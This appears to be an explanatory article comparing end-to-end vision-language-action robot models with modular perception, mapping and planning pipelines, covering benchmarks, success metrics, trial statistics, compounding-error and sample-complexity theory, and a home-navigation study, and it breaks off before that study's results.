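# Single-model versus modular robot agents: does splitting perception, mapping and planning improve reliability?

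## What is being compared, and what counts as reliable?

An embodied agent is a system that perceives and acts in a physical or simulated world through a body, such as a robot arm or a mobile base. Its sensors supply images and joint positions, a program uses these to decide what to do, and motors carry out the decision. This changes the scene, which leads to new sensor readings. *Multi-Agent Embodied AI* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls this loop the perception–cognition–action cycle. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that early systems ran the loop on rigid preprogrammed rules and adapted poorly to anything new.

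Large models trained on internet data can now serve as the middle of that loop. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of a kitchen table, it can name the objects or break a request into steps. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot actions. Developers usually build one by training an existing VLM further on recordings of robots under human remote control. The term VLA comes from Google's 2023 model RT-2, which represents movement as text. It divides each dimension of the gripper's motion into 256 intervals, so that a movement becomes a short string of numbers, which the network outputs the same way it outputs words.

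Engineers now build robot agents in two broad ways. In a single-model design, one large network maps observations and an instruction directly to actions. In a modular pipeline, separate components for perception, mapping, planning and motion pass defined outputs to one another. Roboticists disagree about which design completes tasks more reliably, and many working systems combine elements of both.

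### One instruction, five designs

In *LADDER* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, a task's horizon is its number of subgoals. The instruction "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate" has a horizon of two, because placing each object is one subgoal.

A single VLA receives the whole sentence, the current camera images and the joint positions, and outputs a short run of movements called an action chunk. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write this as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a chunk Aₜ given the observation oₜ, which includes the instruction. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *TiPToP* that one such model, π0.5-DROID, outputs 15 actions at a time and runs at 15 steps a second. The cycle then repeats with new images, so the arm adjusts to what has changed (closed-loop control). Nothing outside the network records that the carrot has arrived. Most VLAs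 receive only the current images, so the model has to work out from them that only the spoon remains. The network also doesn't signal when it has finished, so it keeps running until something else stops it.

The π0.5 model from the company Physical Intelligence keeps one network but adds a step. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, have it output a phrase such as "pick up the carrot" before it outputs any movement. With o for the observation, ℓ for the instruction, s for the subgoal phrase and a for the actions:

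π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ)

The same model computes both factors, the subgoal less often than the actions. The instruction ℓ is absent from π(a | o, s). Once the phrase "pick up the carrot" exists, the movement depends on that phrase and the observation alone, so a wrong phrase can produce a well-executed wrong movement. (Confusingly, both Shen and colleagues and *LADDER* use the DROID version of π0.5 as a plain VLA, full instruction in and actions out.)

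A planner above a VLA uses the same product, but a different network computes each factor. In *Hi Robot* (2025), a VLM turns an open-ended request into short commands and a VLA carries them out. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the general loop. The VLM receives images and the instruction and outputs "put the carrot on the plate". The VLA acts on that command until a termination condition is met. The VLM then receives a new image and outputs the command about the spoon. The condition may be a timer, the VLM's prediction of how long the step will take, or a success detector. Only the success detector is a verifier, a component that judges whether the robot has achieved the subgoal.

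An orchestrator is a model that plans, calls robot policies or tools, checks the results and decides what to do next. GPT-Policy, one of the systems in *LADDER*, calls one tool at a time. Its tools are motion primitives, which are prewritten actions such as "grasp this object". To put a carrot on a plate, the model calls a grasp on the carrot and a placement over the plate, receives a new image, and can call the grasp again if the carrot has landed beside the plate. CaP-X, another orchestrator, generates a whole Python program and checks the scene after the program ends. Orchestrators overlap with the planner-above-a-VLA design, because a VLA can itself be a tool. In *LADDER*, for example, VoLo could move the arm only through a VLA.

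TiPToP, a system by Shen and colleagues, is a full pipeline that starts with one pair of pictures from a calibrated stereo camera on the wrist. One network estimates depth and another proposes grasps, while a VLM names the objects and translates the sentence into a logical goal, here On(carrot, plate) ∧ On(spoon, plate). A segmentation network outlines each object, and the software merges everything into a 3D model of the table, which serves as the map. Task and motion planning (TAMP) then searches jointly for a sequence of symbolic actions and the collision-free movements to execute them. If a cup blocked every grasp on the spoon, the planner would look for a longer plan that moves the cup first. Finally, a controller follows the trajectory open loop, without checking the scene again. If the carrot slips, the arm still goes through the motions of placing it and then turns to the spoon. Open-loop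 execution is a design choice in this version, and Shen and colleagues name replanning after each step as an obvious extension.

For mobile robots, the map is more literal. *CLASH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes "brain-body" systems in which a planner picks the next waypoint and a separate controller drives the robot there. Its own version keeps a map of the places the robot has already passed and the connections between them.

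### Two kinds of splitting, and a question about training

People use "modular" and "hierarchical" for largely unrelated ways of dividing a robot agent. Splitting by function assigns perception, mapping, planning and movement to different components. Splitting by time scale pairs a slow component that chooses subgoals with a fast one that moves the body. Whether developers train the parts together and whether the system checks its own results are two further, separate questions.

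| Design | Split by function | Split by time scale | Parts trained together | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single VLA | No | No | One network | None built in |
| One network, subgoal first (π0.5) | No separate modules | Yes | Yes | None built in |
| VLM planner above a VLA (Hi Robot) | Planning apart from movement | Yes | Usually not | Only with a success detector |
| Orchestrator with tools (GPT-Policy) | Yes | Yes | No | New image after each call |
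| Pipeline (TiPToP) | Yes | Plans once, then tracks the plan | No | None in this version |

Systems that match in one column can differ in the others. NVIDIA's humanoid model GR00T N1 runs a VLM at 10 steps a second and an action module at 120, but its developers trained the two jointly, and the VLM passes on internal features that no person can read. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) also pairs a slow level with a fast one, but it fine-tunes each separately and passes information between them as plain text. An experiment that favours one of these designs gives little evidence about the other.

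Published labels do not reliably show whether a system is one model or several. *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) classifies the pairing of a slow VLM with a fast action module as monolithic, while Kadam and Parsa give it a separate class. Kadam and Parsa count π0.5 as one network with an internal hierarchy, as its designers do, but *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes it as two components and calls it hierarchical. A claim that "hierarchy helps" therefore means little unless one knows which components the system contains, who trained them and on what data.

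### Success, progress and robustness

Success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task, but studies define completion differently. *LADDER* requires every subgoal to hold at the end of the episode. MolmoSpaces, a benchmark on which Shen and colleagues tested their pipeline, counts a trial as a success if the goal is met at any moment during the run. A robot that puts both objects on the plate and then knocks the spoon off would pass in MolmoSpaces and fail in *LADDER*. In the navigation tests of Wang and colleagues, success means stopping within three metres of the goal. In tests on physical robots, a person often decides whether a trial succeeded, and people can disagree. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) describe how three members of their own group watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and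 tip the cup over on the table. Two of them scored the trial a failure and one a success.

Subgoal progress is the share of required subgoals that the robot completes. If the robot has put the carrot on the plate but left the spoon on the table, progress is 50% and success is zero. The measure shows where a system fails. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a pancake-flipping policy that completed the task in only 4 of 23 trials, though it picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23. Nearly all of its failures happened afterwards, when it had to lift the pancake.

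Robustness is measured by how far a robot's success rate falls when the scene, an object or the wording of an instruction changes, for example when a plate is further to the left, a spoon is unfamiliar, or "dish" replaces "plate". *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), which adds mirrors to a robot's surroundings, compares each altered scene with the same layout unaltered and reports the fall in percentage points. These figures need to be given with the starting rate, because a robot that never succeeds shows no fall and so counts as perfectly robust. A fall from 20% to 10% is also only 10 points, compared with 30 for a fall from 90% to 60%, but it is proportionally larger because it halves the robot's successes.

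### What ten trials can tell

Suppose one robot completes half its trials and another completes 80%. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with such a count. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of trials and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its endpoints are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) prints the values for ten trials, and the same formula gives those for fifty.

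| Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 50% | 24% to 76% |
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 37% to 63% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 67% to 89% |

After ten trials each, the ranges overlap from 49% to 76%. Overlap alone does not rule out a real difference, but Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, also gives no clear evidence of one. Equally good robots would show a gap at least this large about a third of the time. After fifty trials each, the ranges no longer overlap.

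Thirty points is a big difference, though, and smaller ones take more trials to detect. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60% success rate from 70% takes about 356 trials per system, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Few laboratories run that many on hardware. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites one careful team, at the Toyota Research Institute, that runs 50 per task and policy. Studies with five or ten trials per task can still be informative when they pool results from many tasks. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark with ten episodes per task, warns readers to treat its per-task figures as coarse indicators only.

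The formula also assumes independent trials under fixed conditions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, which gives a Wilson interval of 43% to 82%. After the lab was reorganised, the policy succeeded in 0 of 8 trials with the shirt in the same starting positions. More trials on the original day would have narrowed the interval but would not have shown that the policy would fail after the reorganisation.

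### What a fair comparison holds constant

Kadam and Parsa argue that new architectures usually come with new data, base models and training schedules, so nobody can tell which change produced the gain. Five conditions matter most when comparing single-model and modular robots.

- The base model. In *LADDER*, GPT-Policy runs on GPT-6 Astra and the orchestrators above VLAs use Gemini 3.7 Flash by default, so the gap between them mixes design with model. Hu and colleagues avoid this by staying within one model family and changing one component at a time.
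- The training data. TiPToP uses no robot data. Its opponent π0.5-DROID had 350 hours of demonstrations on the same type of robot.
- The sensors. TiPToP plans from one calibrated stereo view, while π0.5-DROID receives a continuous stream from two ordinary cameras. In LADDER's simulations the tool-calling systems and TiPToP receive exact depth from the simulator. Wang and colleagues report that hierarchical navigation systems beat end-to-end ones, but the hierarchical ones had a panoramic view and the others a single forward camera.
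- The time budget. LADDER allows 20 seconds per subgoal on one of its two arms, and its clock stops while a system computes. A planner that needs a minute to answer loses nothing there. On a real table it loses the minute.
- Who ran the trials. Designers know how to place a camera or a carrot so that their own system copes. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that an evaluator who does not know which policy is running alternate between them in one session. Shen and colleagues mark which real-robot scenes they ran themselves (8) and which an outside team ran (15).

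No experiment can meet all five when the designs differ this much. A pipeline with no robot training has no training data to equalise, and a VLA trained on ordinary images cannot take a depth map as input. Researchers can instead change one part of one system, which shows what that part does, but only inside that system. Or they can compare complete systems as people would deploy them, which helps a buyer choose but leaves the cause of any difference unknown. Both kinds of evidence are useful, but a comparison of whole systems is not proof about modularity.

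### The usual claims

Liang and colleagues summarise the standard arguments for each side in a table. The "hierarchical" column describes dedicated perception modules, an explicit planner and a list of predefined skills, which is close to a modular pipeline. The "end-to-end" column describes VLAs. The entries are general judgements without measurements, so they are most useful as claims to test.

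| Aspect | Hierarchical | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable in structured tasks, limited in dynamic settings | Superior in complex, open-ended tasks, dependent on training data |
| Interpretability | High | Low |
| Generalisation | Limited by human-designed structure | Strong, but sensitive to gaps in the data |
| Real-time response | Low, since communication between modules adds delay | High, since perception maps directly to action |
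| Computing cost | Moderate | High |
| Other strengths | High reliability, easy use of domain knowledge | Minimal error accumulation |
| Other weaknesses | Poor coordination between modules, low adaptability | Low generalisation outside the training distribution |

A VLM planner above a VLA fits neither column of the survey's table. The survey also lists Mobility VLA among the end-to-end models, although this navigation system has a VLM above a separate map-following controller. The end-to-end column lists strong generalisation in one row and low generalisation in another. Reconciling these entries requires stating how far a task lies from the training data, which robustness tests measure.

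Some entries look doubtful as general rules. Mapping perception directly to action does not guarantee speed, because large networks are slow. Kadam and Parsa list RT-2, which has 55 billion parameters, at one to three steps a second, whereas GR00T N1 reaches 120 by separating its slow and fast components. "Minimal error accumulation" is true only of errors passed between modules. A single network still acts thousands of times in a long task, and its small errors can compound because each one moves the arm into a position slightly less like those in its training data. Developers adopted action chunks partly to reduce this compounding.

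## Why might splitting the system help or hurt in theory?

Errors add up between the steps of a task as well as between the movements of an arm. Suppose a task has n independent steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the robot never goes back to repair anything. It then completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. At 80% per step, the robot completes a five-step task 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time. To complete it 90% of the time, the robot needs a success rate of about 98% on each step.

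This applies to a single VLA placing five objects just as much as to a pipeline. The pipeline adds a second chain inside each step. If a placement needs a correct detection, depth estimate, grasp and path, and each is right 95% of the time, the placement succeeds 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time. A single network also has to find the object and judge its distance, so this calculation doesn't prove that modules hurt. The network's errors at those jobs are combined into one success rate, which may be above or below 81%.

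Assuming that steps fail independently can make the estimate of a robot's reliability too low or too high. Suppose each of five steps succeeds on 80% of tables. The robot could complete the task on as many as 80% of tables if the same difficult ones cause the failures at every step, but it never completes the task if each step fails on a different fifth of the tables. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, prove a bound that holds however the failures are related. For a network that works through intermediate results, the error on the final answer is at most the sum of the errors on the steps, each measured with the earlier steps correct. Five steps that each fail 2% of the time therefore all succeed at least 90% of the time. If each step fails 20% of the time, the errors sum to 100% and the bound guarantees nothing.

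### Adding a check after each step

A verifier lets the robot try again. It accepts a finished step with probability a and rejects an unfinished one with probability b. This model assumes that the robot repeats the step after every rejection, that a wrongly rejected success has to be redone, and that attempts are independent. If p is the probability that an attempt finishes the step, each attempt has four possible outcomes, shown here for p = 0.8, a = 0.6 and b = 0.97.

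| Step | Verifier | Probability | Value | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Done | Accepts | pa | 0.480 | Advances correctly |
| Done | Rejects | p(1 − a) | 0.320 | Repeats needlessly |
| Not done | Rejects | (1 − p)b | 0.194 | Tries again |
| Not done | Accepts | (1 − p)(1 − b) | 0.006 | Advances wrongly |

The system moves on only after an acceptance, so the probability that the step is truly done when it does so is

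pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)) = 0.480 / 0.486 ≈ 0.988

Over five steps, that gives 0.988⁵ ≈ 0.94, compared with 0.33 without the check. Each step takes 1/0.486 ≈ 2.1 attempts on average, or about ten for the task.

Expressing the same result as odds shows which verifier errors matter most. The odds that an accepted step is done are p/(1 − p) × a/(1 − b), here 4 × 20, or 80 to 1. Raising b from 0.97 to 0.99 triples them to 240 to 1. Raising a from 0.6 to 0.9 only takes them to 120 to 1, though it cuts the attempts per step to 1.4. Rejecting finished steps therefore mainly slows the robot, while accepting unfinished ones makes accepted steps much less reliable. If the verifier accepts finished and unfinished steps equally often, the odds stay at 4 to 1 and the robot only wastes time.

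The assumption most likely to fail is that retries are independent. A robot might always succeed in four scenes out of five and always fail in the fifth, perhaps because the spoon is glass and the camera can't see it. Its average success rate is still 80%, but retrying gains nothing. In the fifth scene, the robot keeps failing until the verifier wrongly accepts an attempt, after about 33 attempts on average, and then moves on. If bad scenes occur independently at each step, a five-step task succeeds 33% of the time, the same as without retries. Real robots presumably fall somewhere between this case and fully independent retries. A retry is more useful if something changes between attempts, such as the camera angle, the grasp or the wording of the command.

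The verifier's errors can also repeat. A VLM that mistakes a carrot beside the plate for a carrot on it will probably do so again in the next image. If the same model plans and checks, one mistake can both cause a failure and hide it. For example, a model that mistakes an orange pepper for the carrot can have the robot put the pepper on the plate and then accept the result. A value of b measured on obvious failures will then be too high for the failures that occur in practice.

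Repeating a step can also be impossible or harmful. A robot can't undo a water spill, and a second attempt at a finished placement can knock the carrot off. Time also limits the number of retries. With at most three attempts per step, a system that stops when it runs out of attempts completes all five steps only 45% of the time, compared with 73% for one that moves on to the next step anyway.

None of this requires separate perception or planning modules. A verifier can monitor a single VLA, as long as something divides the task into steps the verifier can check.

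### Compounding error inside one policy

Training a VLA on demonstrations by a human expert is a form of imitation learning, and in 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how fast its errors can compound. Let ε be the probability that the learned policy chooses a wrong action in a situation the expert would have reached, and T the number of actions in the task. If mistakes did no further harm, the policy would make about εT of them. But a mistake can take the arm somewhere that no demonstration covers, where the policy may get every remaining action wrong. The policy has a chance ε of making such a mistake at each of T actions, and each one can lead to up to T wrong actions, so the worst case is on the order of εT² mistakes.

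A robot arm that acts 15 times a second for a minute takes 900 actions. With ε = 0.0001, εT is 0.09 but εT² is 81. If the arm instead carries out chunks of 15 actions between observations, it makes only 60 decisions, and εT² falls to 0.36 wrong chunks. This generously assumes that a whole chunk is as likely to be right as a single action.

The quadratic growth is a worst case. Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell showed in 2011 that it becomes roughly linear if an expert also labels the situations the learner gets into and could quickly recover from them. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) cites later work on imitation by Foster and colleagues, in which using the same policy at every time step is essential to avoid extra dependence on task length.

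Splitting by time scale can shorten the stretch over which errors compound. If a planner divides T actions into n subgoals of equal length, the bound falls from εT² to n × ε(T/n)² = εT²/n, so five subgoals cut it to a fifth. This only works if each subgoal begins in a state similar to those in the low-level policy's training data. If the arm is in an unfamiliar position, issuing the next command isn't enough, and the system must first restore a familiar state, for instance by moving the arm back to a standard pose.

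A motion planner that computes its path from geometry doesn't imitate demonstrations, so it can't drift away from them. But it depends on its map, and in an open-loop pipeline such as TiPToP, an error in the initial map affects every later movement.

### How many examples does it take to trust a system?

The formulas so far treat the success probabilities as known, but in practice they have to be measured. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argue in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* that decomposition helps with this measurement. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and their example is a car that must almost never fail.

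Let ε now be the failure rate that the designer will tolerate. If some system in the class being considered is perfect, then by standard learning theory, training takes roughly V/ε examples, where V is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can sort into successes and failures in every possible combination. Even checking a finished system takes on the order of 1/ε examples. For example, a tester needs something like a million cases to tell a car that fails at most once in a million cases from one that fails twice as often, because with far fewer than half a million, even the worse car would usually show no failures.

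A decomposed system can sometimes avoid this. The car hits another vehicle only if it misses the vehicle and the vehicle is in a dangerous position. Missing a vehicle somewhere in the image is much more common than missing one directly ahead, so a tester can measure the miss rate from far fewer examples. Call the two events z₁ and z₂. The argument needs them to be approximately independent, meaning that for some modest constant c

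P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c P(z₁)

If an accident requires T such events, z₁ to z_T, to happen together, its probability is at most cᵀ × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T). For three events with a probability of one in a million each and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Whole-system testing could not realistically show that an accident is that unlikely.

The bound for the complete car adds up the parts. Provided that all the submodules work at once at least half the time,

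P(system fails) ≤ 2 × (sum of submodule failure rates) + P(system fails | every submodule works)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the last term is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it covers. For robots, this assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because the term also includes every case in which each module meets its own specification but the combination still fails, such as when a correct map arrives too late. Measuring the term directly means testing the whole system, which again requires the 1/ε examples that decomposition was supposed to avoid.

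The exponential gain also depends on redundancy. Failure probabilities multiply when several parts must fail together, such as a camera and a radar both missing the same car. In a pipeline that relies on a single depth estimate, one bad estimate is enough to make the robot lose the carrot, so the modules' failure rates add.

Even with two sensors, c may be large. Suppose each misses 1% of objects. If their errors were independent, both would miss one object in 10,000. But if transparent objects defeat both sensors, so that the second misses half of what the first misses, then c is 50 and both miss one object in 200. Checking that c is 1.1 requires observing some joint failures, but these are rare, and the method was meant to avoid waiting for them.

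For now, the saving matters less for robot arms than for cars. If a robot fails one trial in ten, its failures show up quickly, and 1/ε is only ten. The saving matters more as developers aim for robots that run for months without harming anyone.

### When the final result gives too little to learn from

A network can fail to learn a task even when it has enough examples. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) describes a task in which that direction carries almost no information about the function the network should learn.

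Each example contains k small images, each showing one straight line that slopes up or down. The network must report whether the number of downward lines is odd or even. One part scores each image and another combines the scores. The end-to-end version is trained only on the error in the final answer, while the decomposed version uses the same architecture but is also trained on the correct slope for each image.

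The slope labels split the problem into two parts that are each easy alone, and with them the network quickly reached a good solution for every number of images (k) tested. Without the labels, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three or more, even with 20,000 training iterations instead of 2,500.

Their theory explains why. Let H be a collection of possible target functions that are uncorrelated with one another, and F the training error as a function of the weights w. The variance of the gradient across the possible targets measures how much the gradient reveals about which of them is correct:

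Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|

Here G(w) is an upper bound on how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights, and |H| is the number of candidates. For odd-or-even questions about an unknown subset of d bits there are 2ᵈ candidates, so the signal shrinks exponentially with d. In the paper's experiments, training did no better than guessing at around d = 30. A second theorem covers an idealised form of the image task, with normally distributed inputs and a linear rule for each image's label. It bounds the signal by G(w)² × O(√(k log d / d))ᵏ, which falls very fast as k grows. Both results assume a differentiable network and a squared error or similarly well-behaved classification loss, but they hold for any architecture, so a bigger network doesn't help.

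Odd-or-even tasks are extreme because getting two of three slopes right leaves the final answer no better than chance. In most robot tasks, a learner can use near misses. For example, a gripper that closes a centimetre from the carrot is closer to success than one that closes a metre away. The theorems show that training on outcomes alone can fail badly, but they don't show that it does for tasks like picking up carrots.

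### Theorems about showing the steps

Work on language models has since made the comparison more precise. Joshi and colleagues study a generator that applies the same rule T times, each time reading the string so far and adding one token. The last token is the answer. During training, the learner sees either only the answers or every token along the way. In both cases, it is tested only on the answer.

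V now stands for the VC dimension of the rule for a single step. Learning from answers alone requires a number of examples that grows at most in proportion to T × V, where T is the length of the chain, and for some rules it does grow that fast. When the steps are visible, V × log T is enough. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the log T, so with visible steps the number of examples need not depend on the length of the chain for any rule of finite VC dimension. They also showed that with answers alone the number can grow with chain length at almost any rate between constant and linear, so longer chains require many more examples for some problems but not for others.

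The gap in computing time can be even larger. Joshi and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for learning a simple rule from visible steps, where the rule compares a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold. No polynomial-time method can learn this rule from answers alone if a standard assumption related to cryptography is true.

Visible steps help only as much as they reveal. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, replace the usual d/ε examples, where d measures the complexity of the class, with d/I(ε). The quantity I(ε) measures how readily an example exposes a candidate whose answers are wrong more than ε of the time:

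I(ε) = min over such candidates of −log P(its steps and answer both match the true ones)

Suppose a candidate gives the wrong answer 1% of the time. If its steps look wrong on half of all inputs, I(ε) is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, and the learner needs about 70 times fewer examples to rule it out than it would with answers alone. If its steps are wrong only when its answer is wrong, I(ε) is about 0.01 and the steps add nothing. Steps would also add nothing in a robot data set that labels every moment "do the task".

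Human demonstrations vary, since one operator moves the carrot first and another moves the spoon first. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) extends the theory to generators that choose tokens at random. For a random version of the weighted-sum rule and a chain of length d², a learner needs about d/ε examples if it sees the intermediate steps and about d²/ε if it sees only the answers, ignoring logarithms. Seeing the steps never increases the number of examples needed, because the learner can ignore them.

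Learning every step correctly can be harder than learning the answer. Hanneke and colleagues constructed a case in which the generator looks up an arbitrary bit for each prompt and then alternates that bit with zero. After an even number of steps the answer is always zero, so a learner can predict it without any examples. But no learner can learn the full chain, because the arbitrary bits follow no pattern. A rough physical parallel is a robot sweeping everything off a table. If its pipeline has to name each object first, it must solve a difficult problem that the task doesn't require.

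These results may not carry over directly to robots, because they mostly concern a finite set of tokens, one correct answer, and test inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs. Robots move continuously, can often succeed in several ways, and change their later inputs when they make mistakes.

"End-to-end" also means something different in the two fields. Joshi and colleagues point out that imitation learning always shows the learner the expert's full sequence of actions, so it counts as learning from visible steps. A VLA trained on demonstrations is supervised at every movement, even if nobody has labelled its subgoals. The nearest robot counterpart to learning from answers alone is a policy trained by trial and error with a reward only at the end.

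### Is it the supervision or the separation?

The learning results favour intermediate supervision, which can also be used to train a single network. In the experiment with sloping lines, both versions had the same architecture and differed only in the labels. Wies and colleagues prove that a single recurrent network, given labels for the intermediate results, can learn in polynomial time a task that no polynomial-time method could do noticeably better than guessing without those labels. Their guarantee assumes that the task breaks into a manageable number of simple subtasks, each depending on only a few earlier results.

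Joshi and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to split the system. When each step has its own rule, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas steps that share one rule provide training data for each other. The comparison with robots is loose because the modules of a robot pipeline do different jobs, but a shared policy can learn about grasping from every grasp in its data, while a policy dedicated to carrots learns only from examples with carrots.

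There is also a direct test on a robot model. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiate-and-Inject*, put a second copy of a small robot policy, VIMA, in front of the first. They tried the pair with and without training the front copy to predict the current subtask. Their full system, iSTAR, adds a learned graph of how objects and actions relate. These are the success rates on the four difficulty levels of a simulated benchmark, in per cent:

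| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small VIMA | 72.4 | 73.8 | 71.1 | 35.0 |
| Two copies, no subtask supervision | 72.4 | 73.6 | 72.4 | 34.0 |
| Two copies, subtask supervision | 74.8 | 76.0 | 74.9 | 37.7 |
| Full iSTAR | 78.6 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 44.3 |
| One large VIMA | 73.9 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 59.0 |

Adding a second copy made almost no difference until that copy had subtasks to learn from. Supervision alone added only two to four points. On the hardest level, a larger single model beat everything else, which Hou and colleagues attribute mainly to one kind of task with unusually complex prompts. On a real arm, a single VLA averaged 67% when given only the goal and 73% when also given a list of subtasks, while iSTAR reached 84%. The list sometimes caused errors, as when the arm tried to open a lid that was already open.

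Hou and colleagues also offer a theorem in favour of choosing a subgoal before acting. Their upper bound on error grows as √(T log|C|) for choosing subgoals and as √(T log|A|) for choosing actions directly, where |C| and |A| are the numbers of possible subgoals and actions. The subgoal bound is smaller if there are fewer subgoals than actions, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The paper's count of subgoals is also doubtful, because it adds up the options for each attribute, although choosing one of ten objects and one of ten places gives 100 combinations, not 20.

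Separate modules have advantages that these theorems leave out. Developers can train a depth network on millions of images that involve no robot, and a collision checker needs no training because it calculates with known geometry. A comparison that gives both designs the same robot demonstrations will miss these advantages.

### What an interface throws away

The main theoretical objection to modules concerns what passes between them. Let X be the camera image, Z the message that perception sends on, and A the action that a later module chooses from Z alone. For any fact Y about the scene,

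I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; Z) is the mutual information, the amount that Z reveals about Y. This is the data processing inequality. If the message omits something, no later module can recover it from the message, however capable it is.

Say a mug's handle is equally likely to point left or right, and the arm has to approach from the handle's side. If the perception module passes on only the words "mug on table", the best possible grasping module succeeds half the time, but with the image it could succeed every time.

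The inequality applies only when the message is the next module's only source of information. π0.5 still has the current image when it chooses a movement, so the handle remains visible and only the wording of the instruction can get lost. If someone asks the robot to put the carrot on the plate gently and the subgoal is "pick up the carrot", the word "gently" is lost. Sending the image alongside the text, or sending a richer map, passes on more information but makes the interface more complicated.

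Discarding information can also be useful. A planner that never receives the colour of the tablecloth cannot come to depend on it, which may help when the tablecloth changes. Single networks also discard information from layer to layer, but training on the robot's actions shapes what they keep. In a modular system, the designer of an interface has to guess in advance what later modules will need.

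A similar problem affects training. Developers usually train each module to do well by its own measure, but the modules that score best may not make the best robot. For example, one depth network might be wrong by 4 millimetres everywhere, while another is wrong by 1 millimetre on flat surfaces and by 20 at the edges of objects, which make up 5% of the image. The second has the lower average error, about 2 millimetres, but a gripper that closes on edges would do better with the first. Altabaa and colleagues describe the same mismatch in their setting. The error in the answer can never exceed the combined error in the steps and answer, but a learner that reduces the combined error may be working on mistakes that never affect the answer.

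Another mismatch arises when developers train a later module on perfect inputs. A grasp planner trained only on complete object outlines may perform badly when a real segmentation network cuts off the end of a spoon, just as a robot trained on demonstrations can when it drifts away from them.

Training the modules together on the final task addresses both mismatches, but gradients have to pass back through the interface between modules. They pass easily through numerical features but poorly through interfaces that people can read, such as a sentence or a symbolic goal. If developers also drop the labels for intermediate steps and train only on the final outcome, they risk the same uninformative gradients that stopped the network from learning the task with three sloping lines.

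## Do separate perception, mapping and planning help robots navigate?

Mobile robots often use a map to connect perception to planning. The map records where things are but little of what they look like. In simulation and in real homes, researchers have compared robots that plan using such a map with networks that turn images directly into movements.

### From camera image to map to movement

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) sent a wheeled robot into unfamiliar homes to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. At each step it could move forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees or stop. A trial succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the right kind of object.

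Their modular system begins with a segmentation network, trained on ordinary photographs, that labels the objects in the camera image. A depth camera supplies the distance to each pixel. If a pixel lies u columns from the centre of the image at depth Z, the point it shows is

X = uZ / f

to the side of the robot, where f is the focal length in pixels. The robot's images were 640 pixels wide and covered 42 degrees, so f is about 834. A chair 278 pixels left of centre and 3 metres ahead is therefore 1 metre to the left. A laser scanner tells the software where the robot is. If it is 2 metres east and 3 metres north of the map's origin and facing east, the chair is 5 metres east and 4 metres north.

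The software repeats this for every pixel and flattens the result into a top-down semantic map. The map is a stack of grids with cells 5 cm wide. Each kind of object has its own grid, and four more hold obstacles, explored floor, the robot's current position, and its past positions.

Until the goal object appears on the map, a small exploration network uses the map and the goal's name to pick a new destination every 25 steps. Training by trial and error on simulated home layouts let the network learn where people tend to put toilets and couches. Once the goal object is on the map, it becomes the robot's destination. A classical path-planning algorithm finds a route around obstacles and recalculates it after every step.

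The system that Gervet and colleagues call classical is also a modular pipeline, with the same map and segmentation network. It differs only in exploration, because it always heads for the nearest unexplored area, whatever it is looking for.

Habitat-Web is an end-to-end system with no map or planner. Image encoders feed a recurrent network, which outputs the next movement and carries an internal state from one step to the next. That state holds anything the system retains about rooms it has visited. The system learned from 80,000 demonstrations by people steering a simulated robot. A separately trained segmentation network labels each image first, so the system isn't purely a single model.

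### Sixty episodes in six homes

Each system attempted the same 60 searches, with at most 200 steps and 20 collisions per search. The intervals use the Wilson formula.

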